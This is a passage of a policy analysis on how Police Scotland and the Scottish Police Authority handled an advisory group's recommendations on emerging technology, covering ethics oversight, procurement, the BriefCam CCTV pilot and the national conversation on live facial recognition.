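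It also matters who asks the questions. The workstream wanted "an independent triage process" for the sixth case, but the framework gives the data ethics triage to Police Scotland's own Chief Data Office. The chief data officer also chairs the internal oversight group, whose members include data scientists, a legal adviser and the force's data protection officer. One office inside the force therefore has great influence over which projects outsiders see. (The chief data officer was also a member of the workstream that endorsed the framework.)

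The independent group would come under the SPA and combine academic, legal, ethical and data science expertise with strong links to the community. It could advise the police to proceed, amend the project or reject it, but the police would make the decision. The draft left open whether to publish this advice. Publishing it would make the police explain themselves if they ignored it, but members might be less frank, and the force might feel that it was asking for permission.

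The timing is also inconsistent. Under the framework, the independent group should start at the design stage and advise before significant decisions. The final report's list puts independent scrutiny "during delivery", which on the normal project route comes after the SPA has approved the money. The advisory group may have used "delivery" loosely, but taken literally, its list would bring in the outside experts too late to influence the purchase.

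### Evidence, pilots and standards

Under Recommendation 1, policing bodies should keep following the Green Book and include the available evidence on benefits and drawbacks. An appendix in the Scottish Government's edition of the final report matches the depth of the evidence review to a project's risk and cost. Every business case should have a basic assessment of the evidence, and medium-risk or expensive projects should have an evidence review. High-risk projects should have a more thorough review, ideally with outside input, and may need new independent research if there is little existing evidence.

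Pilots could supply some of the missing evidence. Recommendation 6 was to consider small trials, with outside evaluation where appropriate, and to develop a standard way of running them. The appendix also advises planning the evaluation of a high-risk tool before the police acquire it, and measuring conditions beforehand. The kiosk trials included neither step. In their joint response, Police Scotland and the SPA pointed to better examples, including externally evaluated trials of body-worn cameras for armed officers and of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

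Recommendation 5 was to train officers who use or monitor new technology, especially AI, in their equality, human rights and data protection duties. The two bodies called this "business as usual", but supported the claim only by referring to the force's values and to a plan to keep staff safe and well equipped. They did not describe any training in the three subjects. They also presented recommendations 1, 2, 6 and 8 as largely reflecting what they already did. (Recommendation 8 is to keep reassessing risks, and updating the impact assessments, for as long as a technology is in use.)

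Recommendation 15 asks the police to map where personal data will go and who is legally responsible for it, a point the Information Commissioner's Office had already raised about phone searches. The advisory group was particularly concerned about private companies that process personal data to train algorithms for the police. Police Scotland replied that it was introducing a system to map its main data flows, starting with the most critical data.

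Recommendation 7 contains several separate ideas about technical standards:

- The police should design systems that work with those of other agencies and meet scientific and data protection standards.
- They should consider a policy on algorithmic impact assessment, which means examining an algorithm's likely effects before using it.
- They should publish their algorithms through the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Standard, a common format for public bodies to disclose the algorithmic tools they use.
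- They could consider a national "clearing house" to ensure robust scientific standards for AI.

Police Scotland and the SPA welcomed a discussion of national standards with government and industry. They argued that with common evidence, each new force would not have to prove the same technology again. That makes sense for technical accuracy, but less so for effects that depend on where and how officers use a tool. Their joint response did not address algorithmic impact assessment or the publication of algorithms.

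### Procurement

None of the 18 recommendations is devoted to procurement, although most business cases are for buying technology. The group put its main advice on procurement in the appendix, as "key consideration" 8.8, and labelled it a "learning point" instead of linking it to a recommendation. The group said procurement must comply with the law and best practice, including on data protection, human rights and equality. It also noted Police Scotland's principle of reusing existing technology before buying, and buying before building, but thought building in-house might sometimes be better, with data protection designed in from the start and independent quality checks.

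The legal workstream had gone further in its own recommendation 14, which the Scottish Government published separately. It wanted more attention paid to where police technology comes from, and suggested that the police and other public bodies might need to develop more of it themselves for cyber and data security. It also suggested national procurement standards or a code of conduct, and wanted the police to publish a shortened business case for any proposed purchase, with an account of the ethical issues.

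That last idea is the most useful, but it does not appear in key consideration 8.8 or the final recommendations. It would have let the public read the case for the kiosks before the police bought them, or see that no case existed. Commercial confidentiality would justify removing some prices and technical details, but not the reasons for wanting the tool.

### What happened after the joint response

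Police Scotland and the SPA planned a short-term working group to "close out" each recommendation. It would report to the force's Change Board and propose quarterly updates to an SPA committee, with evidence from business cases where relevant. The joint response listed no financial or personnel implications. That is hard to reconcile with the cost of independent research and evaluation for high-risk projects, or of the data ethics framework, which had already required a new post at about £54,000 a year.

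In June 2023 the force was still piloting the framework, and the independent data ethics group was still "proposed". Both bodies said they were "fully committed" to implementing the framework and promised to keep it under review, but gave no date. The advisory group had asked for an effectiveness review 12 months after the rollout. It is unclear whether the rollout was completed, the review took place or the police formally adopted the sixth case.

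Police Scotland now refers to a "Rights Based Pathway" for new technology. The Scottish Police Authority's *Rights Based Pathway* (2026) records that the force presented it to an SPA committee in June 2023, the same month as the joint response. In FutureScot's *Police Scotland to press ahead with live facial recognition technology*, the force listed the pathway, business cases and operating procedures among its next steps. The pathway may have absorbed some of the group's proposals, but its name does not show whether it includes a sixth case or independent data ethics scrutiny.

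### BriefCam in Aberdeen

A pilot in Aberdeen gives some idea of how the process works in practice. BriefCam is AI software that searches CCTV for objects, vehicles or people by description, such as "red jacket", so that officers do not have to watch hours of footage. Its consultation page, which Police Scotland (2024) updated in September 2026, gives the dates of the pilot as 14 September to 14 December 2026. It uses about 100 public cameras. (O'Sullivan still described the pilot as a proposal in November, but by the force's account it was already under way.)

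BriefCam can also match faces. In an earlier reply to an information request, Police Scotland said it would disable this function "at an engineering level", and the 2026 update confirms that officers cannot use it in the pilot.

The force surveyed the public and its own staff in spring 2024, more than two years before the pilot. Of 1,369 respondents, 52% said they would feel safer knowing that the police could use such technology locally, and 84% wanted clear guidelines. The respondents included 141 current or former police staff, so fewer than half of the other respondents may have said they would feel safer.

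In May 2025 someone asked the force for the business case, impact assessments and contracts. Police Scotland's *Freedom of Information Response* (2025) said that the force was still exploring the software and was not operating it. The 2026 update reports "a full review of data and ethics considerations" before approval, but does not give a triage rating or mention a sixth case or an independent group. After the pilot, the force will present an evaluation to its senior leaders and the SPA, who will consider a national rollout.

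This example illustrates how the group's proposals might apply and is not a record of what the police did. The initial business case would compare BriefCam with other products and with employing more people to watch footage. Its evidence review could use the College of Policing's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* (2026), a project due to finish that April.

In the triage, BriefCam might score medium on human decisions, because officers check its matches before acting. It might also score medium on intrusiveness, the framework's rating for surveillance that stays at a familiar level but is newly automated. The data could score high, because the cameras record many people unconnected to an investigation. A search for religious clothing could affect some groups more than others. The question about scale refers to the full rollout, so the reviewers would have to consider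 all of Scotland, not only Aberdeen.

The Chief Data Office would have to decide whether BriefCam, with mostly medium answers and one or two high ones, needed independent scrutiny. If it did, the independent group could ask whether officers would search live footage as well as recordings, since the 2024 survey described both. The sixth case would then explain why the time saved justified the intrusion and set limits on the searches.

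The pilot's evaluation would need to compare search times with and without the software, and count wrong matches, missed matches and any police action that followed. If the force later wanted to switch on face matching, it would need a new assessment under the group's definition of an emerging technology.

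## Who was to scrutinise the police, and what was the public to be told?

The SPA was supposed to be the main check on Police Scotland, yet it had let the force buy the cyber kiosks without asking whether they were lawful. The advisory group thought oversight had improved a great deal by 2022 and mostly proposed building on it. Three academics whose comments the group printed were more doubtful, mainly about how independent the scrutiny was.

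### The memorandum of understanding

In June 2021 the two bodies signed an agreement on handling sensitive plans early, the Scottish Police Authority's *SPA / Police Scotland Joint Memorandum of Understanding* (2021). It covers any new strategy, policy or practice that is likely to raise significant ethical, privacy or human rights concerns, or to have a significant effect on public confidence in the police. Cost is not a criterion. Previously, according to the Scottish Government's edition of the final report, only proposals above a financial threshold went to the SPA. (The kiosk contract had fallen just below one.)

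Under the memorandum, the force writes a short description of the plan and its purpose and discusses with the SPA whether it qualifies. If it does, they agree how to oversee it and how to consult ethics panels, staff associations and the public. They also consider a trial and plan a short report on the results after the change. SPA staff can review the impact assessments and ask for more assurance.

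This gives the SPA early warning but not a veto. Neither the SPA nor ministers can direct the chief constable on a specific operation, and the memorandum does not change that. In urgent cases the chief constable can act first and follow only the "spirit" of the agreement. If a plan is judged not to qualify, the reasons must be recorded but need not be published, so outsiders may never learn of a project that should have qualified.

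The current version, the Scottish Police Authority's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU) on engagement and communication* (2025), adds data protection impact assessments to the list of checks. It also covers "significantly revised" practices, not just new ones. That is an improvement, because the police and the SPA had both defended the kiosks as nothing new.

### Four lines of defence

The SPA describes the wider system as "four lines of defence".

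| Line | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Management | The staff and managers doing the work | Keep risk registers, performance data and impact assessments |
| 2. Internal oversight | Police Scotland's risk, assurance and inspection team; data protection officers; the SPA's audit committee | Monitor the first line |
| 3. Internal audit | Independent auditors whom the SPA appoints | Report to the SPA's audit committee on the first two lines |
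| 4. External review | Mainly the police inspectorate, Audit Scotland, the police complaints commissioner, the ICO, the UK regulator of investigatory powers and local authorities | Assess the first three lines from outside |

Parliament's justice committee and the Scottish Human Rights Commission also belong to the fourth line, at what the group called a secondary level.

Although there are many of these bodies, few concentrate on technology. No board in Police Scotland or the SPA deals only with emerging technology or ethics. The inspectorate was more likely to examine the service that a tool affects than the tool itself. The Justice Sub-Committee on Policing, which had exposed the problems with the kiosks, ceased to exist in 2021. Holyrood's *Police Scotland planning to introduce live facial recognition amid human rights row* reports that the force paused its plans for live facial recognition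 in 2020 after the sub-committee called the technology a "radical departure" from policing by consent.

Most parliamentary scrutiny now falls to the Criminal Justice Committee. Under the oversight workstream's draft scheme, which the Scottish Government published, the police would inform that committee of any project with "large" ethical implications and hold a public consultation.

The SPA's role is also less clear than the table suggests. Ross (2023), in *Technology for a Policing Purpose*, wrote that the SPA should scrutinise proposals openly but also "advocate for the use of new technology" to the public and to regulators. The two roles are compatible if the SPA examines a tool first and promotes it only if it passes. Ross did not specify that order, and a body that has already promoted a technology may find it harder to reject a particular purchase.

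### Advice from outside the police

Genevieve Lennon, a legal academic, wanted the SPA to get its own assessment of a new technology without relying on Police Scotland. She argued that oversight bodies may struggle to understand what they are overseeing, and so need money to hire technical advisers from outside the force. Someone should also work out in advance how much extra work a new tool would create for each regulator, including the Biometrics Commissioner, whose office is small.

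Lennon also wanted to make some consultation compulsory. The oversight workstream had listed many organisations the police might approach, and Aston noted that the police were not obliged to engage with many of them. Lennon thought the Biometrics Commissioner should be involved from the start in anything that affects biometrics.

Her last point was that the Police Investigations and Review Commissioner, who handles complaints and investigates incidents involving the police, could not open an investigation without a referral or complaint. This is a particular weakness with surveillance, because people who do not know a tool has been used on them will not complain. Lennon said changing this would need legislation. The Scottish Parliament has since widened the commissioner's role in the Police (Ethics, Conduct and Scrutiny) (Scotland) Act 2025, which provides for reviews of police practices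 and policies. That partly meets the criticism, although reviewing a policy is not the same as investigating what happened to a particular person.

Little of this appears in the 18 recommendations. Recommendation 16 is that the SPA and other oversight bodies should keep requiring assurance that the police have sought external evidence and engaged with the public, and should use subject experts to inform their own scrutiny. The recommendations do not include a requirement for the police to consult a named regulator or a call for ministers to pay for independent technical advice.

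In reply, Police Scotland and the Scottish Police Authority welcomed the advisory group's recognition of their current approach and said they had set up a permanent, jointly chaired professional reference group. That group might give good advice, but the police share it with their overseer, whereas Lennon wanted the overseer to obtain its own advice.

### The ethics panels

Police Scotland also had four tiers of ethics advisory panels, where people discuss a dilemma and advise the officer who must decide:

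- Regional panels of officers and staff consider local and operational matters.
- National panels, also internal, consider matters affecting the whole force.
- An independent panel, which an outside member and a deputy chief constable chair together, draws members from across society. It has considered drones and body-worn cameras.
- A youth panel involves members of the Scottish Youth Parliament.

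Aston found no sign that the force published the panels' minutes. Business cases also had no clear place for the panels' advice, so a project team could hear an objection without leaving any public record of it. The group wanted outside experts on the internal panels and a new section in the full business case explaining how the advice had shaped the plan. It also wanted summaries of the meetings published, and this became part of recommendation 9. The joint response to that recommendation does not mention the summaries.

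In the Scottish Government's edition of the final report, Marion Oswald questioned whether the panels had the expertise and independence to influence technology projects. She compared them with the data ethics committee at West Midlands Police, which has specific terms of reference and principles for reviewing projects. That committee was semi-independent and the force was committed to it, though Oswald acknowledged that it also had trouble with resources and with the line between ethical and legal advice. She wanted Scotland's panels to follow a project from proposal to use. She also thought it crucial for the planned independent data ethics group to publish its papers, advice and minutes, and to have a budget for administrative support.

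Birgit Schippers had similar concerns about who would appoint the members of independent panels, what expertise they would have and how anyone would guarantee their independence. She suggested merging ethics and law into one case. That could prevent a panel from treating a legal duty as just another consideration, although the panel would then need good legal advice.

### Measuring the effects

Several recommendations concern tools already in use. Recommendation 11 is that policing bodies should plan evaluations early and regularly tell the public how they are using the technology and whether it has brought the promised benefits. Recommendation 17 is that the SPA and other oversight bodies should keep reviewing benefits and harms.

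Under Recommendation 18, which is weaker, policing and scrutiny bodies "should consider" routinely collecting and publishing data on equality and human rights effects, at least for high-risk projects. According to an appendix in the Scottish Government's edition, the group wanted ethnicity data, the equality results of trials, and figures on how many Scottish images the police databases hold, like those the SPA already publishes on DNA and fingerprints.

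Police Scotland and the SPA answered that all three recommendations reflected what they already did. For recommendation 18, they cited the memorandum's requirement for impact assessments. Those assessments mostly predict a tool's effects on different groups, whereas the recommendation concerns recording its actual effects. The force then said it would "publish and share with the public what we can" and look at building this into its normal work. Its monthly figures on kiosk use show that it can publish data routinely, but they do not by themselves show whether the kiosks affect some groups differently from others.

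### How to consult the public

In Recommendation 9, the group asks the police to keep developing a Consultation and Engagement Framework, which came from a workstream chaired by a police official. The framework's 12 "key considerations" set a fairly demanding standard. The police should start early, be clear about what people can influence, and include some formal consultation. They should reach the groups most at risk of harm, listen to their own staff, and involve the public in writing guidelines. Afterwards they should report what people said and how the police responded, and continue the dialogue while the technology is in use.

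According to the Scottish Government's edition, people can ask a court to review whether a decision made after a formal consultation was lawful, but nobody can formally challenge a public body for ignoring the results of engagement. Cases in England and Wales have also shown that a consultation may be open to question if officials developed the options badly, and that it should not rely too heavily on websites.

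The group's main Scottish example was body-worn video. Police Scotland ran 13 focus groups and two national surveys, which drew about 9,000 responses each, and later added a formal consultation. One lesson was to have outside organisations check the evidence given to participants.

The workstream had described using focus groups to understand what leads people to support or oppose a technology. Aston wrote that police who plan to introduce a technology should say so, and should not use engagement to work out how to "foster acceptance". They should listen to concerns when deciding how, "or indeed if", to introduce it. She also wanted them to hear from people who had been suspects, as well as victims and the general public.

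The joint response welcomed recommendation 9 and promised to implement the framework in full. It said that consultation makes decisions better, though not easier.

### Practice codes and complaints

Recommendation 3 would have policing bodies publish an Operational Practice Code, written with outside input, before introducing a technology that affects how they police people. The code would set out when officers may use the tool, the limits and safeguards, and who checks that officers comply, so that the public could hold the police to it. It would lack the legal weight of a statutory code, but the police could write it much faster.

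Police Scotland and the Scottish Police Authority (SPA) said this was already their practice and gave two examples, drones and body-worn video for armed officers. The drones are an awkward example because three months earlier the SPA's *Advocacy for and Overseeing the Adoption of Technology for a Policing Purpose* (2023) had listed what went wrong with them: no completed impact assessments before the purchase, no code of practice, and minimal public consultation. The response may refer to material that the force published later, but that would not meet the group's aim of publishing first.

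The cameras are a better example, since Police Scotland consulted on them and commissioned an external evaluation. It also published an *Equality and Human Rights Impact Assessment* for their use in armed policing. The assessment is useful but serves a different purpose from a code. To meet recommendation 3, a code for the cameras would need to set out for the public when an armed officer should be recording, who may watch the footage and how to challenge a breach. The joint response describes the force's documents as an "explanation" of benefits, limits and safeguards, and does not mention writing them with outsiders.

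Recommendation 14 says the police, the SPA and the complaints commissioner should explain how to complain before a new technology comes into use, and make the process accessible to everyone, including disabled people. If a technology directly harms someone's human rights, those responsible should provide an effective remedy, such as an apology, compensation or stopping the activity. Police Scotland and the SPA replied that complaints processes already exist and that they learn from them. They did not address remedies or the proposal to publicise the process beforehand.

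### The national conversation

The largest exercise to test these ideas came in 2025, when Police Scotland, the SPA and the Biometrics Commissioner held a "national conversation" on live facial recognition. Martyn Evans, then chair of the SPA, had promised it in June 2024. The Scottish Police Authority's *National Conversation on Live Facial Recognition* (2025) links it to the memorandum and also to the "proportionality principle" in the advisory group's oversight workstream, so the review's influence here is explicit. (An SPA official had led that workstream, so the SPA was partly following its own advice.)

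The organisers asked about three possible uses:

- in nightlife areas at set times, where there is a risk of sexual or violent offences and offenders target women
- at transport hubs and other likely places, to find vulnerable missing people
- at large indoor events, to spot terrorism suspects or people whom the law bars from attending.

An online survey ran from 10 April to 4 May 2025 and drew 2,694 responses. Asked about live facial recognition in general, 49% were comfortable with Police Scotland using it and 48% were uncomfortable. For each of the three uses, about 60% were comfortable. The description of each use mentioned a serious threat or a vulnerable person, which may explain some of the difference. But in written comments, people said the police should not use the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland*.

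The SPA warned that the respondents did not represent the Scottish population. It could not break down the results by ethnicity or disability because too few people from some groups replied. That is a serious gap, because unequal error rates between ethnic groups are one of the main objections to the technology. Earlier polling had found more support, with 66% in favour in 2021 and 72% in 2025, but people were asked in those polls about using the technology to find people wanted by the police.

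Twenty-six organisations took part in five focus groups, and none gave unqualified support. Some participants suggested that a court or an independent body should authorise each deployment, and proposed a central register of uses and an independent annual report. Others cautioned that new layers of approval might add little. Some argued that the force had to consider the technology because of its legal duty to improve people's safety and wellbeing. Many wanted legislation first, and some said that guidance written by Police Scotland would not be enough. A code of practice under recommendation 3 would therefore not have satisfied them.

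Most of the written submissions opposed the technology. Organisations feared that it would deter people from protesting and would misidentify people from ethnic minorities and trans people. The Equality Network, a charity that had taken part in one of the April sessions, raised the technology's likely effect on LGBTQIA+ people in its *Letter to SPA from EN and ST on Live Facial Recognition technology* (2025). About 70 delegates attended a conference in May, with speakers from organisations including the Metropolitan Police, the ICO and the University of Stirling. Some delegates said they would have liked more from a human rights or equality perspective.

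The exercise did well on several of the group's tests. It came early, the organisers published unflattering results, and they heard from strong critics. It did less well at reaching the people most at risk, and it was not a formal consultation. The Scottish Police Authority's survey page, *Live Facial Recognition*, called it "an exploratory conversation" and promised separate public engagement before any decision to introduce the technology.

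It is harder to judge how open the police were to a negative answer. Steve Johnson, the assistant chief constable who presented the findings, told The Times that he would introduce facial recognition "tomorrow". The police denied that the outcome was "pre-determined", according to FutureScot's *Survey results show public split over use of live facial recognition technology*. Johnson's remark does not prove that it was, and Aston had asked the police to be frank about their intentions. But the remark raises some doubt about whether the police came to the exercise to listen, as they said.

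On 21 August 2025, deputy chief constable Jane Connors told the SPA that the force would "move ahead with the detailed work". The decision became widely known in September. Her colleague Bex Smith called the survey results on the three uses "really positive for us". She did not mention the even split on the general question in the remarks FutureScot quoted.

Fourteen organisations, including Amnesty International, urged the force to abandon the plan immediately, citing privacy, bias and the lack of parliamentary scrutiny. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said the decision "flies in the face of recommendations from rights and equalities groups". The decision did go against the recommendations of most of the groups that took part, though the police had never promised to follow them. The force had not broken its promise of further engagement either, because it had decided only to develop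 proposals and had not yet decided to deploy anything. It had said in May that it would hold a formal consultation, using recognised polling methods, before any operational decision.

By October 2026 Assistant Chief Constable David Ferry was citing a different consultation, on the force's biometrics strategy, as evidence of public support and of a demand for scrutiny. O'Sullivan reported that the use under discussion had also shifted to football disorder, after trouble at a cup tie at Ibrox stadium in March. Keeping banned supporters out of a ground resembles the third use, but the 2025 survey had asked about indoor events, and nobody had asked the public about outdoor football. Focus group participants had warned that permitted uses tend to expand. The police inspectorate, one of the external bodies in the fourth line of defence, had itself raised the idea of using the technology at matches.

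### The rights pathway

Any proposal would still have to go through the Scottish Police Authority (SPA). William Webster, the commissioner for England and Wales, told O'Sullivan that this would presumably mean following the SPA's "Rights Respecting Pathway", and that a technology of this kind "would have to go through many hoops" if the pathway was to serve a purpose. He presumably meant the "Rights Based Pathway" that Police Scotland refers to. The SPA's summary of that pathway does not list the steps.

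The pathway may have come from the advisory group's work, since the same SPA committee received both the pathway and the joint response in June 2023. However, the joint response does not mention the pathway in its answers to any of the 18 recommendations. The 2021 memorandum had already mentioned a "shared critical pathway" for assessing sensitive plans, so the idea could equally have come from that agreement.
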